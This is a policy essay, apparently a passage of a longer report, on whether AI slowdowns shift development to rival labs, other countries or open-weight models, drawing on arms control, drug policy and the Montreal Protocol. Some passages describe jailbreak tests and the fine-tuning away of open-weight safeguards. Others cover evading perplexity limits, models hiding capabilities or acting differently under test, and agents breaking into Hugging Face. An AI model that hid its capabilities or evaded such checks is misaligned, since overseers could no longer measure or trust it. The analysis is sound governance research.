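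The current version, in force since July 2026, also contains opposing commitments to delay development in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a "highly capable" model of its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety similarly depends on the size of its lead.

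A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither commitment covers a competitor that has an equally capable model and weak safeguards, which is the case that people who worry about displacement have in mind. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which leaves the decision to its managers (Anthropic, 2026).

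A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer has released or built a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The clause is also far from the spirit of OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

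The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks if several companies apply it in turn. Suppose each poorly protected model independently carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. After the first company releases one, each later company adds slightly less than 2 percentage points and can argue that the world was already in danger. After five companies, the chance is nearly 10 percent. Williams and Freund make a related point about Anthropic's old clause, which gave the company a reason to argue that its own contribution was small even when it wasn't.

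Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI has since gone the other way in at least one respect, by making its monitoring mandatory. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. OpenAI made the change because of its own accident, so it is poor evidence that restraint by one company spreads to another, but it does count against the idea that competition always weakens safeguards.

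### Calls for a slowdown

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later more than 1,300. They included Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The statement is more conditional than some coverage suggested, and none of its signatories promised to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary.

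Several company leaders went further in September and called for a slowdown. President Trump responded with the warning about China described earlier. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

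The lawsuit matters for displacement, although it doesn't show that anyone slowed down. Joint slowdowns are suspect under competition law, while a company is mostly free to slow down alone. A joint slowdown shifts much less development to rivals, so if the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from coordinating, the law pushes them towards slowing down alone, which rivals can most easily offset.

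OpenAI now supports "pacing the frontier" through collective action by the laboratories and government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete proposals on this "soon". A company gives up very little by making statements like these, and they may even help it by making later rules fit its plans. The two-week pause, the delayed runs and the compulsory monitoring are better evidence of restraint because OpenAI gave something up for them.

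### Whether strict laws drive laboratories away

Companies often warn of "regulatory arbitrage", in which an activity moves to wherever the rules are lightest. Abiri cites an example from May 2023, when Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several offices there.

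Product launches give the warning more support. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could process images from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the EU almost three months later than in the United States. However, Meta's main complaint was about data protection law, which is older than the AI Act, and neither company moved its research. In both cases, Europeans went without a model while its development continued as before in America.

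The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trains it. A laboratory that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply unless it gave up the European market, so it would gain little by moving. Laws of this kind therefore tend to affect where and when companies sell their models more than where they locate their laboratories.

California's SB 53 is an even weaker test of whether regulation drives developers away. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that a stricter bill, SB 1047, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing frameworks. Both remain in San Francisco, but a law that required so little was very unlikely to make them leave.

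Abiri argues that the warning is wrong in general, and that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental rules. One review that Abiri cites found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This research is a reasonable guide to moderate rules that companies can satisfy by spending some money, but a poor guide to a cap on training, which companies can't satisfy by spending more and which keeps them from doing what they most want to do.

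The evidence so far supports Abiri's view of existing laws. Belrose predicted that laboratories would move abroad if a government imposed a pause, but none has.

### Whether the rivals are less careful

If work moved to a competitor, the harm would depend on which one. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, including Anthropic. The leading Chinese open-weight developers were not among the twelve that the evaluation group METR listed at the end of 2025.

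Outside safety ratings put some American AI developers in the same range as Chinese ones. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) and two American ones (Meta and xAI) were in the D range. Work that left Anthropic could therefore go to a much lower-rated company within the United States. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which disadvantages Chinese developers because some of their obligations come from government rules instead of voluntary frameworks.

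In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, on DeepSeek's R1 and several American models. R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. However, the center belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and both the models and their safeguards have changed a lot since.

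Those two percentages do not imply a risk ratio of 12, because the danger from a model that agrees to help with a cyberattack also depends on how useful its help is. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites a joint American and British government analysis from July 2026 that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind. Weaker abilities therefore offset some of the carelessness for now, but they will offset less of it as followers catch up. The risk ratio could then rise during a long pause even if no developer became more careless.

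A good rating also didn't stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Axios reports that every major AI laboratory had disclosed recent cyber incidents by August. We can't judge which company is most careful by counting incidents, because companies with more capable models have more ways to cause an accident, and companies with better disclosure are more likely to make one public. But the incidents make it harder to assume that work is safe because it stays at a leading American laboratory.

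Open-weight models raise the ratio for a different reason: their safeguards are easy to remove. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. That behavior is stored in the model's weights, the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned, so anyone with a copy can train it away. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic doubted that a sufficiently dangerous model could pass the required safety tests if its weights were public, because additional training would probably remove the safeguards.

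The best way to make open models safer is probably to leave dangerous knowledge out of their training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models trained without certain biological texts resisted later attempts to teach them the material for much longer than models with ordinary safeguards. The method doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt, and it is hard to apply to hacking because the same knowledge is useful for writing ordinary software. It also works only if the developer chooses to use it before releasing the weights, since the developer's caution has little effect after that.

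### China's undecided policy on open weights

Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, leakage from a Western restriction depends partly on whether the Chinese government continues to allow their release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this to mean that China had decided to keep releasing models whatever the risk.

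Webster thinks they read too much into one line. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he ended by urging better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. Chinese rules on generative AI already require equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

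The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has not, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They also have good reasons to like open releases, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut the high prices of American companies.

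American chip controls may have given Chinese AI companies another reason to publish their model weights. Webster points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve many users while also training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. That would be an unwelcome form of displacement, because a policy meant to limit Chinese AI would have encouraged Chinese companies to release it in the form that is hardest to control. The mechanism is plausible, but Webster lists it among several motives, and nobody has measured how much it contributed.

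Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity and the state already watches the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese citizens. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change it. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's authoritative theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay did not set any rules about model releases.

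If China restricted open weights, its best new models would become harder to substitute for restricted American ones. But it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, so a restriction would do the most good if it came before the release of the first open model dangerous enough to justify it. The case for a restriction would also be hardest to prove at that point.

### Whether followers slow down when leaders do

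Rivals may be unable to keep their pace when a leader stops if much of their progress comes from distilling the leader's models. Everything so far assumes that they can.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving an existing model with 32 billion parameters. After extensive reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 73 percent when it was instead trained by distillation, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared mainly with R1. Distillation was both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

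Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies copy American models in this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This detail is the most relevant to a pause because it suggests that MiniMax saw something worth copying in each new release.

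We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the companies learned from them. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiment, so they could have made a large difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number in that experiment, and they seem unlikely to explain much of its success. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and has long supported chip controls, so it had reasons to present the copying as important. Willison notes that in July Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", while Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

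A simple example shows what partial dependence on copying would mean. Suppose a follower is six months behind, moves at the leader's usual speed, and gets half of its progress from copying. The leader then stops for a year. The follower can keep copying the leader's existing models, so it catches up after about six months. With nothing left to copy, it continues at half speed and ends the year three months ahead. If it had not depended on copying at all, it would have ended six months ahead. (In practice the follower would slow down gradually as it ran out of things to copy, so catching up would take longer than six months.)

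What the leader stops therefore matters. If it stops training but keeps selling its best model to everyone, followers have plenty of time to copy that model. If it also limits access, as Anthropic did by offering Mythos 5 only to selected partners, followers have less to learn from. An access restriction could therefore slow a competitor's next model even if it sends some users to that competitor, so counting lost customers doesn't capture its full effect.

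If a crackdown on distillation succeeded, followers would fall further behind, which would give a cautious leader more time to stop. But they would also have to make their own progress, so they would no longer slow down when the leader did.

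## Policy designs that limited substitution

The design of a restriction partly determines how much work moves to rivals. Six designs have limited substitution at least once in drug control, arms control or other fields, and each has also failed somewhere.

### Controlling a chokepoint

Outsiders can't expand if they lack an input that few suppliers make. In the early 1980s, the US Drug Enforcement Administration traced much of the country's illegal methaqualone, a sedative better known as Quaaludes, to powder from a small number of legal factories abroad. American officials persuaded those countries' governments to stop or limit production. In the Monitoring the Future survey, the share of American high-school seniors who had used the drug in the past year fell from about 8 percent in 1981 to 0.2 percent in 1993.

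Traffickers had pressed the powder into pills, but most had not learned to make it. American users could also easily switch to other sedatives, so few people had much reason to rebuild the supply. In South Africa, where demand was stronger, underground laboratories took over production. American controls on methamphetamine ingredients also worked only briefly, because producers found replacements.

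A near-monopoly does not always prevent substitution. China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, when it cut exports in 2010. Prices rose severalfold, which made it profitable to open mines in Australia and the United States, and manufacturers found ways to use less. By 2018 China's share of mining had fallen to about 70 percent. But China continued to dominate refining, which is harder to establish than mining, and its 2025 restrictions disrupted car factories abroad.

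In AI, the hardest steps to copy are making advanced chips and making the machines that produce them. Export controls apply when a chip is sold. Gomes wants control to continue afterwards, through chips that can securely report what they are running and limits on computing power for work without such reports. The main obstacle, which Gomes acknowledges, is that chips already in use lack these features. Another is that developers who can't get the best chips would use larger numbers of weaker ones, according to one analysis Gomes cites.

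### Defining the restriction by purpose or effect

If a law lists the things it bans, people can switch to something that isn't on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids this with its "general purpose criterion". Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but banned in a bomb. The convention's lists of chemicals guide inspections and do not define what is banned.

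The 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, showed the value of a ban that covers more than the listed chemicals. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents not yet on the lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Member states added the family to the lists the following year.

A good definition did not fully prevent substitution in Syria. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces then turned to chlorine. International investigators found reasonable grounds in 2023 to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The convention clearly banned this use, but inspectors could not remove every cylinder of chlorine, because it is also used to purify water. Since chlorine is much less lethal than sarin, the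 nerve agent that killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, the risk ratio of this substitution was probably well below 1.

When drug laws list the substances they ban, chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally. Ireland in 2010 and the United Kingdom in 2016 responded by banning the sale of any substance for its psychoactive effect, except alcohol, medicines and a few others.

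The British ban ended open sales quickly. More than 300 shops closed or stopped selling the drugs, according to the government's 2018 review, and past-year use among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 2.6 to 1.2 percent in the first year. But street dealers took over some of the trade, and homeless people in particular kept using synthetic cannabinoids. Deaths involving the new drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. So the law seems to have stopped many casual users but had much less effect on the people at greatest risk.

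The Irish evidence is also mixed. Smyth, Kelly and Cox (2017) found that treatment episodes involving these drugs fell by 48 percent among young adults between 2010 and 2012. But in European Union surveys, the share of young Irish people who had ever tried the drugs rose from 16 percent in 2011 to 22 percent in 2014. The two results are compatible if more people experimented while fewer became dependent. Some of the people surveyed in 2014 may also have tried the drugs before the ban.

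An AI law could similarly define the restricted class by a model's capabilities instead of its training compute. But a regulator can test capabilities only after the model exists, whereas it can know a training run's compute in advance. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes an intermediate measure, perplexity. Perplexity and the closely related "loss" measure how well a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, and lower numbers are better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

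Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage. One divides it into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.84, and the other into 300 fragments with an average loss of 0.70. The total loss is 210 in both cases, but only the second model appears to have reached the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this particular problem.

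Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could train on unusual data or change what the model predicts, and it might be unclear whether this counted as cheating. Under the limit, companies could also keep inventing better training methods without using them. Those methods could leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, preferably with an additional limit on research into training methods.

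The main obstacle to defining AI restrictions by effect is measuring what a model can do. A chemist can establish what a molecule does to the body, but a company can make an AI model look weaker than it is, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol (1987) phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its negotiators had reason to fear displacement, because a country that stayed out could have made CFCs for everyone else. *Article 4*, the treaty's section on trade as published by the UN Environment Programme, therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Bans on exports to non-members and on products containing the chemicals were to follow. A country could not avoid later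 rules by accepting only the original treaty, because it counts as a non-member for any substance whose controls it has not accepted.

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits reversed the incentive to stay outside the treaty. Without such limits, each country that joins leaves more of the market to outsiders, but under the protocol each new member was one more country that outsiders couldn't trade with. Suppose there are 100 similar countries, staying outside saves each of them 10 units of cost, and losing trade with each member costs 0.2 units. An outsider loses 4 units when there are 20 members and 16 when there are 80, so it gains by joining only once there are more than 50. The negotiators ensured a large membership from the start by having the treaty take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

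Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits the protocol's ban on trade with non-members for removing the competitive advantage of staying outside, but also mentions financial and technical help. The council campaigns for climate policies that use trade in a similar way. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries. The protocol also had the advantage that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling the replacements. Because these factors were all present at once, nobody can say how much the trade ban achieved alone.

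The most serious known evasion of the treaty came from within its membership. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A later study traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The increase equalled about 4 percent of yearly emissions at their peak in the late 1980s, and most of it had disappeared by 2019. The reviews that followed found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions, according to a briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2025). A penalty for non-members does not deter a factory that cheats inside a member country. Scientists detected the emissions because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, where instruments can measure it, but detection still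 took about five years.

Penalties on outsiders can also fail when the countries outside the scheme are too large to punish. In 2012 the European Union began to charge for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports. China told its airlines not to comply, the US Congress moved to bar American airlines from taking part, and the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights before it had collected anything.

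*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note written for negotiators of a plastics treaty, describes limits on trade with non-parties as a way to attract members and to stop outsiders from benefiting at members' expense. The closest AI proposal is to ban chip sales to countries outside a pause. Its main obstacle is China, which makes some of its own chips and might value a lead in AI above any trade it would lose. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that nobody could enforce a pause on large states even after detecting a breach. This is a good objection to a pause that the United States tries to impose on China, but a weaker one to a pause that both countries want, because each could respond to a breach by resuming its own work.

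### Coordinating suppliers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. In response, seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under international inspection, and agreed to limit sales of plants that could make bomb material.

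Without a common standard among suppliers, a supplier that refuses a sale loses it to a rival, and the buyer still gets the technology. France had agreed to sell plants for extracting plutonium to South Korea and Pakistan. The South Korean deal collapsed in 1976, and France withdrew from the Pakistani one in 1978. American pressure strongly influenced both outcomes, but a common standard also made it easier for France to give up the sales. Open sales of complete plutonium extraction plants to countries without nuclear weapons became very rare.

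Pakistan then took another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He returned home in the mid-1970s with stolen designs and bought parts separately from European companies, often choosing items that no export list covered. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was outside the suppliers' group, and sent them through Dubai. Western intelligence services exposed the trade in 2003 by having the ship *BBC China* stopped on its way to Libya.

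The Nuclear Suppliers Group had coordinated the companies that could sell a whole plant, but the Khan network needed only designs and ordinary workshops with good machine tools. Supplier agreements hold while few people can make the item, but weaken as the knowledge spreads. Members' own interests can also weaken them. In 2008 the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from its main condition for nuclear trade.

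*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

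Competition law is the immediate obstacle for the group, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. Developers outside the group are a bigger problem in the long run, because any of them that publishes its model weights supplies everyone at once, whereas A. Q. Khan had to manufacture and ship every centrifuge.

### Offering a supervised alternative

The designs so far try to close other sources of supply, but a policy can also reduce people's reasons for using them. Methadone treatment, for example, gives people addicted to heroin a long-acting opioid, often as a daily dose taken in front of a nurse. It prevents withdrawal without the rapid high, so patients no longer have to buy from dealers.

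Methadone treatment has better evidence than any other design here, because researchers have randomly assigned patients to it. A 2009 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that patients on methadone were about a third less likely to be using heroin than those treated without an opioid. The trials were too small to show whether methadone saved lives. In a 2017 review of observational studies in the *BMJ*, Sordo and colleagues found 11 deaths per 1,000 patients a year during methadone treatment and 36 after people left it. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the people who stay in treatment and those who leave.

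Methadone did much more harm when people took it without supervision. American doctors began to prescribe it widely as a cheap painkiller, and yearly deaths involving it rose from about 800 in 1999 to 5,500 in 2007. Most of the increase came from pain prescriptions, not addiction clinics.

Peaceful nuclear cooperation is a similar bargain between countries. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty get help with nuclear energy in return for giving up weapons. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium in return for American cooperation. It now runs four reactors built by a South Korean company.

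However, Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help between 1950 and 2000 were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced military threats. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, which can also cover training and research reactors like India's, while Miller, who found that countries with nuclear power are no more likely to seek the bomb, counted power programmes. Countries that already wanted a bomb may also have sought more help, which could explain some of Fuhrmann's result. A reasonable reading is that help is safest when it provides electricity without the means of making bomb material.

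A supplier must also be reliable. After Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports in 1978, the United States stopped sending fuel to the Tarapur power station it had built in India. France took over as supplier, and India had one more reason to develop its own technology.

Gomes proposes monitored cloud services with subsidised access as the equivalent for AI. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent said their organisation suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Most of those employees presumably want to finish their work faster and would accept a good approved tool. Gomes concedes that people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

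Distillation is a greater obstacle. As with nuclear cooperation, the provider would have to offer the benefit without the means of producing it, perhaps by limiting the volume of answers and watching for systematic copying. Countries also have to trust that the service will continue, and the suspension of Fable 5 has probably made an American offer of supervised access less attractive.

### Agreeing on triggers and checks in advance

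A pause causes less displacement if rivals stop at the same moment, but they are unlikely to negotiate a joint pause quickly during an emergency. American stock exchanges solved a small version of this problem with a standing rule, introduced after the crash of 1987. When the main American share index falls by 7 percent in a day, every American exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. The exchanges used the rule four times in March 2020. Economists disagree about whether such halts calm investors, but sellers clearly can't move to another American exchange when all of them are closed.

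China tried a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. A 5 percent fall in share prices stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. As prices approached a limit, investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance. On the rule's fourth day, the market was open for less than half an hour. A known trigger can therefore bring forward the behaviour it was meant to stop, particularly if ordinary fluctuations can reach it. AI developers who saw a pause coming might likewise hurry to finish a training run.

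*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and other developers, once notified, would stop work on similar models. They would all resume only after they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between companies, a single auditor for all of them, or law.

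Alaga and Schuett find the single auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and might avoid some antitrust problems. A contract between companies would be weaker, since a developer could break it and pay the penalty. They also warn that a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Companies that join would have to keep their frontier models closed so they could still withdraw them.

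*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta proposes measuring each model's potential for damage by multiplying its training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach. Controls would tighten as the result rose, and also if capabilities surged across the industry. Most requirements would rise gradually, so developers would have less incentive to stay just below a sharp limit. That incentive was the weakness of the Chinese stock market rule. But the two US agencies Mehta suggests for the job have no legal power to demand incident reports or enforce the controls.

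Anthropic already uses some of the 2026 proposals. In September, Amodei committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who have access similar to an employee's and check whether it keeps its promises. Arms control offers a good precedent. For thirteen years after the INF Treaty took effect in 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

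*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

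The 14-day waiting period gives rivals very little advantage. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Losing all of that help for 14 days would set Anthropic back by about a week, and the actual loss would be smaller because it can keep using its older models. The gap between the 14-day wait and the 60-day one suggests that competition limits how long a company will wait on its own. If every company adopted the 60-day wait, each would lose more time but wouldn't fall behind the others as a result.

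### How long a verified pause could last

An agreement between the United States and China would need checks on computing sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require each country to move its AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they were switched off. According to the draft, this should be straightforward for the largest data centres, since intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Smaller ones are harder to find and matter more as training becomes more efficient.

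This explains the interest in limiting research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes two facts that would help inspectors: researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can push the frontier forward. The second would no longer help if AI did much of the research. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, Anthropic concedes that AI training is harder to verify than missile silos.

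*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries would keep such an agreement. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. Because this help shrinks as the gap closes, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The leader would have those 12 months to discover a secret restart and respond.

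The time a cheating country would need to catch up shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in Gan's example. A country that cheated after two years would need only 5.74 months. Faster catch-up means less warning, which requires more intensive monitoring. By month 19 the warning time has fallen to 6.89 months, at which point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties.

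| Change to Gan's example | How long both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The costs also leave out the danger of revealing secrets to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. But the mechanism is convincing, and it implies that a pause would last longer if it also slowed chip production and would be harder to sustain between close rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. One plan that Gan examines calls for a five-year pause.

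### Matching designs to the forms of displacement

The table gives a judgement of how each design would affect movement to the three destinations in the claim about AI: other developers in the same country, other countries, and open-weight models.

| Design | Other developers | Other countries | Open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control a chokepoint | Little effect, unless the controls also cover domestic buyers | Strong at first, weaker as China makes more chips | Slows new models, but not the use of existing ones |
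| Define by purpose or effect | Good, if tests are hard to cheat | Only where governments adopt the same definition | Can cover a release in advance, but not recall it |
| Penalise staying outside | Possible through access to customers or chips | Good for small countries, doubtful for China | Weak, because anyone can download a model |
| Coordinate suppliers | Good, if competition law allows it | Depends on China joining | One outsider can defeat it |
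| Offer a supervised alternative | Reduces switching by users, not by developers | Helps if countries trust the supplier | Attracts ordinary users, not people avoiding oversight |
| Agree on triggers and checks | Good, with a common auditor | Untested, and harder between close rivals | Works only before release |

Very little of this rests on direct evidence from AI. Chip controls have been in place for four years, but they restricted a follower rather than the leaders. Nobody has yet tested a common trigger, a trade penalty for staying outside a pause, or a supplier agreement among AI developers. Most of the ratings for other countries therefore depend on how China would respond.

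Another weakness of the evidence from other fields is that successful policies usually combined several designs. The Montreal Protocol dealt with few producers, penalized non-members and paid poorer members. The nuclear nonproliferation system combines supplier controls, inspections, help with civilian nuclear programs and the threat of sanctions. These policies may have succeeded because of the combination, so an AI policy that copied only one part could do much worse.

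### Open weights that are already public

None of the six designs does much about weights that people have already downloaded. The closest precedent may be the files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol that an American group published in May 2013. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to take the files down. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed available on file-sharing sites, so the removal had almost no effect on supply.

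The pistol did not lead to a wave of shootings, but that is only slightly reassuring, because it was fragile and hard to make well, and Americans could easily buy better guns. An open-weight model, by contrast, works immediately, and users can improve it. By 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million, according to Gomes, many of them modified versions of others. Free software also lets people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can see what they do.

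Governments still have some influence over the largest open models, since few people own the hardware to run them at full capacity. A government could require cloud companies to monitor customers who do so, or to stop offering a particular model. This would resemble the British ban on drug shops, which reduced casual use while the most determined users turned to other suppliers. The comparison suggests a modest benefit at best if the main concern is the few people planning serious harm.

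Researchers can't yet estimate that benefit because the available traffic figures, which come from services such as OpenRouter and Vercel, show which open models people use through those companies but not how many people run their own copies.
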